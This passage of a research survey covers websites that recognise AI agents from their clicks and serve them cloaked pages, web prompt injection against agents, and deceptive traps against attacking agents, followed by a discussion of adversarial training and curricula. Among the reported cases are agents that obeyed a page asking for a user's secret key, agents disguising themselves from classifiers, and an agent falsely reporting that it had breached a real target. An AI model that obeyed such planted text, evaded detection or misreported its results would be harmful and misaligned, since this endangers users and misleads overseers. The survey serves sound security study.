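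Recognition also takes time. The average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a short visit may end before the site can reliably recognise the agent.

Unknown models are harder still to recognise, and a site may well mistake a new model for a known one. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and measured how often the classifier rated a visit from that model as less familiar than a visit from a known one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right more than 60% of the time for most models, and 84% of the time for GPT-5.4 on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, but when it was left out, the figure on one shopping set was only 38%.

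### Can an agent disguise itself?

An agent could try to disguise itself by pausing for a random time between actions. These pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary visits. After retraining on visits with random pauses, the classifier recovered most of its accuracy and relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they used.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, which cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier on visits that followed the procedure raised the score to 0.96. Either disguise might protect an agent for a while if its developer kept the method private or changed it often. But if the agent is on sale, a site owner can buy access and record the disguised behaviour.

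### Why identity is useful to an attacker

A site that identifies a visitor from its clicks uses only the visitor's past actions, which any ordinary environment may also use. The site's advantage comes from what its owner already knows about that agent. If the agent is frozen, what the owner learns by practising against one copy applies to every other copy.

An attacker can test pages on a public or commercial model until one manipulates it, then show that page only to visitors that run the same model. The page should keep working until the developer updates the model or the harness. An auditor who checks the site with a different model may see nothing wrong.

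Suppose an attacker has 14 attacks, each effective against only one of the 14 models, and can try one per visit. Choosing at random would succeed about 7% of the time. Choosing with the classifier would succeed roughly 75% of the time if the attacker could wait for a full recording, but only about 27% after ten events. If a single attack worked on every model, identifying the model would not improve the attacker's chances.

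Lugoloobi and colleagues did not carry out such attacks, so their study measures recognition but not the resulting harm. They also describe how a site could give an expensive model confusing pages to run up its user's bill.

### Showing the agent a different page

*Cloaking* means serving different content at the same address depending on who requests it. Dishonest sites have long shown search engine crawlers a page designed to rank well and shown people something else. The Hacker News (2025) describes the version aimed at AI as a variation on this practice. People who use a search engine eventually open the page themselves, but an agent's user may see only the agent's summary.

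Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, described the threat and tested it on a small internal website that showed people technical documentation but told agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test shows that these agents would obey a suspicious request from a web page, but not whether cloaking made them more likely to obey, because no agent met the same request on a page that everyone could see. Cloaking mainly helps the attacker hide the request from people.

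A website can influence an AI agent without giving it instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports demonstrations on websites the company built about invented people. In one, Atlas scored five job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site gave AI visitors a version with grander titles and achievements, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When the same model read the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26.

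The other four candidates received the same scores both times, which suggests that the altered résumé caused the change. SPLX sells AI security products and reports only one ranking for each condition, but the result is hardly surprising, since the model was given a better résumé and had no information showing that a human recruiter would see a different one.

### What happens on the live web

Popular websites refuse AI agents much more often than they deceive them. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular domains, fetching each page both as an ordinary browser and under the names of various AI agents. They could make a valid comparison on 4,705 distinct sites. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same page the browser received, 5% returned an altered page and 21%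 refused the request.

Web pages also change by themselves, through new headlines and rotating advertisements, so comparing two visits by the same browser would have flagged 7.2% of sites. Chen and colleagues therefore fetched each page three times as a browser and counted only differences beyond this normal variation. Most of the remaining alterations had little to do with AI, since an invented bot with an unfamiliar name also received an altered page on 2.9% of sites.

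The researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. On three of them the text was harmless, such as documentation written for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text into the pages it gave to AI agents.

This finding matches earlier reports about *Time* magazine. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received each article as a stripped-down text file. About a quarter of these files contained an advertisement, which made up 41% to 70% of the text. People and Google's search crawler received the normal page. *Time* labelled the advertisements as sponsored, but Lane points out that a system that splits the page into pieces may keep the advertiser's claims and lose the label.

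Some websites also contain hostile text aimed at AI, though most of it isn't cloaked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Some were meant to manipulate reputations, and others to stop AI systems from using the site's content. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 77 sites had text matching typical phrases of this kind, and 76 of them served the same text to ordinary browsers.

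Malicious cloaking may be more common than these figures suggest. An attacker's site is unlikely to be among the most popular in the world. The survey also sent requests under a declared name without behaving like an agent, so it would have missed sites that identify agents by how they click and scroll.

### The price of giving a name

The refusals penalise agents that identify themselves honestly. In one set of tests, 61% of the refusals that software received under AI names disappeared when the same software called itself Chrome. Many sites seem to refuse requests more because the claimed identity is unproven than because an agent sent them. Anthropic's real page fetcher, which sends requests from addresses Anthropic has published, retrieved 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

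Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should be able to prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. That would get honest agents into more sites, but it would also reveal their identity to hostile sites, which would otherwise have to infer it. Zychlinski recommends the opposite, that agents vary their technical traces to blend in with human visitors. Chen and colleagues also suggest that an AI service fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would catch the *Time* advertisements, provided the site did not recognise the second request.

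Websites may soon be able to identify the person using an agent as well as the agent itself. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a scrambled user ID now lets sites act against one account using a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses it.

### Misleading an agent that attacks

Defenders can use the same methods when the visitor is the attacker. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques against AI agents that break into computer networks. Some hide valuable targets behind misleading information, some trap the agent in loops that waste its effort, and others plant *honeytokens*, bait that reveals an intruder who takes it. Most of the techniques exploit weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory and bias, without relying on hidden instructions to the agent. They need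 no access to the attacker's model. The defence succeeded every time in tests on 11 practice machines from hacking competitions.

A defender can also use cloaking to send an attacker somewhere harmless. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model plans decoys from an application's source code before the application goes online. Once a visitor's behaviour confirms that it is an attacker, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In the experiments, agents broke into copies but never into a real target that had this protection. An agent that breaks into a copy may wrongly report that it broke into the real application.

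It is harder to say how much of the protection comes from deception. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a deceptive defence with an equally secure system without deception. Without that comparison, deception may get credit for stopping an attack that failed because someone had fixed the underlying weakness.

Attackers can adapt too. Some early decoys from late 2024 contained hidden instructions that made an agent reveal or sabotage itself, but developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attacking agent correctly identified 19% of a set of open-source decoys under ordinary conditions and 97% when its prompt listed the signs to look for. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites a 2026 study in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

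A defender who identifies the attacker's model could choose traps that work on it, just as an attacker can choose which page to show an agent. But a fingerprint is weaker evidence than a signature because it can be imitated. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which uses fingerprints to check which model runs a coding agent, cites a demonstration that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

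## When does an environment that watches the learner make it more robust?

Developers also deliberately build environments that respond to the learner, because a learner can improve further when the challenge changes with it. In *adversarial training*, an opponent learns to disturb the agent while the agent learns its task. In *automatic curriculum design*, a generator picks tasks to suit the learner's current ability. Either method can fail if the tasks become impossible, and much of the research is about preventing that.

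### An opponent that trains alongside the agent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted robots trained in simulation to cope with real conditions, which never match the simulator exactly. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles an extra force on the robot's feet. An opponent that applies forces to the robot can imitate many simulator errors without the developer having to list them.

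The agent and the opponent take turns training. The agent trains to maximise its reward while the opponent's policy stays fixed, then the opponent trains to minimise that reward while the agent's policy stays fixed. The opponent can push the robot only at certain points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, and only up to a set force. It sees the robot's state but not the agent's weights, and it adapts to the agent only by training against it. So by the strict definition, it is an ordinary environment whose behaviour depends on a long history of past interactions.

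Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five tasks. When tested without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy beat the best ordinary one in two tasks (5,444 to 5,093 for a running robot and 5,854 to 5,418 for a walking one) and roughly matched it in the other three. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant in training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the method to small drones.

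### When the opponent is too strong

Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent with enough force can always stop the agent from succeeding. The agent then gets the same low reward whatever it does, so its updates can't favor one action over another. The opponent that reads the random draw in the box game has this effect, since every policy earns 0 against it.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used the hopping robot to demonstrate the problem. They increased the opponent's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, a purely hostile opponent drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of the run.

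Training can also break down even when the agent could win in principle, because the opponent may learn faster. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the opponent on the damage it causes divided by the square of the force it uses, so a small, well-timed push scores higher than a large, poorly timed one.

### Limiting the damage instead of the force

A single cap on attack strength is crude, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover from almost any false reading, but on the bridge a strong enough attack makes crossing impossible however long the agent trains.

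Their rule limits how much reward an attack may put out of reach, state by state. Let *N* be the most an agent could earn from a given state and action with no attack, and *W* the most it could earn under the strongest attack allowed. An attack is *reward-preserving* at level α if an agent adapted to it could still earn at least

*W* + α(*N* − *W*).

If *N* is 100, *W* is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave the learner able to reach 68. The attack can't do any damage at α = 1, but it can do as much as possible at α = 0.

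The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent learns to be. Ignoring a small correction, the agent switches to a safer route when the extra reward it gains under the strongest attack is more than α/(1 − α) times the reward it gives up in normal conditions. With α = 0.6 that factor is 1.5, so a detour that earns 10 less in normal conditions must earn more than 15 extra under the strongest attack. The maximum attack strength still matters, because if the strongest attack wipes out all reward everywhere, no detour is better under attack and the agent has no reason to avoid the bridge.

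No one can compute *N* and *W* exactly for a neural network agent, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with extra networks that predict how well a slightly outdated copy of the agent would do under attacks of different strengths. At each step, the adversary tries 40 strengths, finds the largest that satisfies the rule, and then draws a strength at random, with a 99% chance that it falls below this limit. It chooses the direction of the attack from the gradients of the agent's own policy and value networks. This adversary is agent-aware in the strict sense, unlike the 2017 opponent.

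The experiments used one task, controlling a simulated two-legged runner. After 20 million steps of ordinary training, the agent trained for another 30 million while the adversary falsified its observations. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over the whole range of attack strengths tested, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one constant strength resisted attacks of that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random during training helped, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 still earned more reward, both with and without an attack.

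This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only three training runs per setting and the researchers picked α and the maximum strengths by searching over results on this same task. In some other tests, specialists did slightly better at their own strength. The experiments also don't cover attacks on the environment's dynamics, such as pushes, though the theory does.

### Rewarding the gap between two agents

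A curriculum generator faces the same danger of impossible tasks. Dennis and colleagues studied a generator that builds small mazes by placing the agent, the goal and the walls. A generator rewarded for the learner's failures can simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes:

1. The generator builds a maze.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt it several times.
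3. The generator and the second agent receive the *gap*, the second agent's return minus the learner's. The learner receives the negative of the gap.
4. All three update, and the generator builds another maze.

Suppose the generator can choose among three levels:

| Level | Learner's return | Second agent's return | Reward of a hostile generator | Reward of a PAIRED generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
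| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Simple maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hostile generator does best with the walled-off goal, and the PAIRED generator does best with the simple maze. Once the learner also scores 0.8 in the simple maze, the gap between the two agents' scores closes, and the PAIRED generator can earn more only by finding a maze that the second agent solves and the learner does not. If faster solutions score higher, the generator gains by choosing the easiest such maze, because the second agent finishes it sooner.

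Dennis and colleagues call the gap *regret*, although it compares two agents on one level rather than a learner with the best fixed policy over a whole run. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and the second agent jointly respond as well as they can, the learner's policy provably minimizes the largest possible gap. When some levels are impossible, this is more useful than planning for the worst case, as a robust Markov decision process does, because a single impossible level gives every policy the same worst case but always has a gap of zero. Neural networks trained this way may never reach the equilibrium, though.

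The learners then attempted mazes designed by people, which they had never seen. Over five training runs with ten attempts each, PAIRED learners did best but still failed most of the time, solving a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Learners trained by a hostile generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

The gap is zero for a maze that neither agent can solve yet, so the generator earns nothing for it, just as if the maze were impossible. Luck can also produce a gap, because in practice the gap is the second agent's *best* return minus the learner's *average*. In a box game with fixed 50/50 odds and ten attempts each, the second agent's best return is almost certainly 1 and the learner's average is about 0.5, so the generator would earn about 0.5 for a game in which there is nothing to learn.

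### Using the learner's own estimates

PAIRED's formal definition makes the generator a function of the learner's policy, but the implemented generator receives only returns. Other methods use the learner's value estimates and need no second agent. One of them, Prioritized Level Replay, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), scores each level by how far the learner's results differed from its value estimates and repeats high-scoring levels more often.

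Trivial and impossible levels both get low scores once the learner knows what to expect from them. A maze that it sometimes solves gets a higher score. The coin-flip problem remains, because a learner that correctly expects 0.5 from the box game is off by 0.5 every time it plays.

In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) used the learner's value estimates to find difficult starting positions for a robot arm that had to separate two hooked objects. An adversary moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, and then the learner takes over. At each step, the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's current value estimate for the arm's position. When started from unfamiliar positions, learners trained this way did better than ordinary ones. The method assumes that the arm can get from any position to any other, because otherwise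 the adversary could leave it stuck.

### Tasks that follow a language model's success rate

Developers of language models have another reason to match tasks to the learner. GRPO reinforces only answers that score above their group's average, so a model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. If a model solves a task 99% of the time and gives eight answers per group, all eight are right in 92% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) calls the case where every answer fails the "zero-reward barrier".

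*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 programs that generate problems at adjustable difficulty and check the answers. One gives the model a list to sort, with longer lists at higher levels. Each program adjusts the difficulty using only the model's accuracy. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds the next level, and eventually it drops the easiest one.

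Adaptive training raised a small model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points after its previous training had stopped helping. Continuing the previous training for more than three times as long added 0.49 points. But the two runs used different problems as well as different ways of choosing them. To isolate the effect of how problems are chosen, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on the same 256 programs with difficulty fixed at a range of 0 to 20. All four did worse than with adaptive difficulty. Adaptive training had reached levels between 0 and 12 by then, so over a third of the fixed range was harder than anything it used. A better fixed range might have done nearly as well, but someone would have to find one for each program.

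In *GenEnv* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues replaced the hand-written programs with a second language model that invents tasks. With *p* as the share of attempts that succeed, its reward is

exp(−β(*p* − 0.5)²),

where β sets how sharply the reward falls away from a 50% success rate. The learner's success rate on the invented tasks began at 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60% as the tasks grew longer. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, its score rose from 14.2% to 54.5%, but on a travel-planning test it rose only from 14.3% to 16.6%. Most of this improvement may come simply from practice on new tasks. A task generator that received no training from the learner's results is the fairer comparison, and GenEnv beat it by 12.3%.

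Some systems use more than the learner's success rate. In *RLAnything* (2026), a separate model identifies mistakes in the learner's failed attempts and rewrites the task with hints. If the learner succeeds too easily, the system makes the task harder, for instance by requiring an object that appears less often. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a system called SCALER adjusts difficulty to keep the learner's accuracy near a target and changes which environments the learner trains on.

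### When the generator and the learner drift together

In these systems, something outside the learner usually determines whether an answer is right. *R-Zero* (2025) removed that check. One copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. The question writer gets the highest reward when exactly half the answers match the most common one. This method raised one model's score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points with no outside data.

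The gains did not last when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round and then fell, ending 11.57 points below where it began. Over the first five rounds, the share of valid questions dropped from 76.5% to 39.5%. A question with a missing condition divides the answers just as a hard question does, so the question writer can receive the same reward for it. This is the coin-flip problem again, except that the generator can produce an unlimited number of coin flips. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the reward captures only "how confused the solver is".

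R-Zero's filter made this worse. It kept only questions with moderate agreement, and by round five 27.6% of those were valid. To test whether invalid questions hurt training, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other.

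The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it groups questions by wording and had split the most common type into 22 groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describe the same narrowing in questions that appear varied.

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) also blame the moving target. Suppose the learner's ability is 0 on some scale and the questions have a difficulty of 0.3. The questions are too hard, so the writer's update makes them easier. Meanwhile the learner improves to 0.5, so the questions are now too easy and the update has gone in the wrong direction. The theorem behind this example applies only when the difficulty lies between the learner's old and new ability, so the error is small if the learner changes slowly. In R-Zero the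 learner trains for a whole round at a time. When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the fourth writer's questions were easier than the third's for every version of the learner, and the fifth's were harder again.

Their solution was to stop watching the learner. They trained the question writer against a fixed model to write questions from documents at a requested difficulty. They then froze the question writer and trained the learner on its questions, from easy to hard. Across three models, average scores rose by 10.9 points. The learner's answers came from a copy that could read the source document, so the improvement has more than one cause. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers some independent support. It studied the model from *Absolute Zero* (2025), which sets and solves its own coding tasks, and found that the model's answers lost variety more slowly when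 the task-setting role was frozen.

Li and colleagues kept the live feedback but added checks for validity and novelty. After ten rounds, their model scored 5.75 points higher than at the start. The validity check depended on examples labelled by a much stronger model, so this system no longer learns without outside data. Watching the learner seems safe when a program, a document or a set of labelled examples provides a standard for what counts as a good task. Without such a standard, a falling success rate is ambiguous. In *π-Play* (2026), a fixed model scored 57.1 on early questions and 45.1 on later ones, which could mean that the questions were harder or that more of them were flawed.

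### Does the robustness hold against a better-informed attacker?

In practice, adversarial training stops with an agent that can handle the opponents it has met. If it instead reached an equilibrium of the zero-sum game between the agent and its opponent, an attacker with the same powers as that opponent would gain nothing by studying the finished policy, just as an opponent that reads the agent's policy gains nothing when that policy is to flip a fair coin.

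Pinto and colleagues tested this by freezing each agent and training a new opponent against it. The adversarially trained agents held up better than ordinary ones. However, the new opponent pushed at the same points as the old one, so the test covers an attacker with more practice but no new powers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) repeated this kind of test with ten new opponents per agent. Agents trained against a single opponent coped fairly well with random noise, but those trained against a group did better against the new opponents. A single opponent can also vary its attacks. In fictitious self-play, an existing method described in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), the adversary mixes its latest attack with an average of its earlier ones. According to that paper, this trains agents better than the 2017 method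 and keeps them from adapting only to the disturbances they meet in training.

Results from other settings suggest that this protection is partial. New attackers beat the retrained runner and the retrained Go programs, and transformers trained against non-adaptive reward poisoning did badly against adaptive attackers. A developer who expects an attacker to read the agent's values should therefore give the training opponent the same access, and test the frozen agent against attackers that were not used in training.

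Limiting the training adversary can leave the agent unprepared for a real attack. A reward-preserving adversary holds back on the bridge, where a real attacker would strike hardest, so the agent may never learn to take a detour if there is one. If the bridge is the only way across, the limit does little harm, because no policy could survive the full attack.

The curriculum studies provide even less evidence about attackers, because they measure success on unfamiliar mazes or reasoning tests and none trains an attacker against the finished agent. KataGo was defeated even though it had trained against itself, an opponent that improved whenever it did, so general skill may not be enough.
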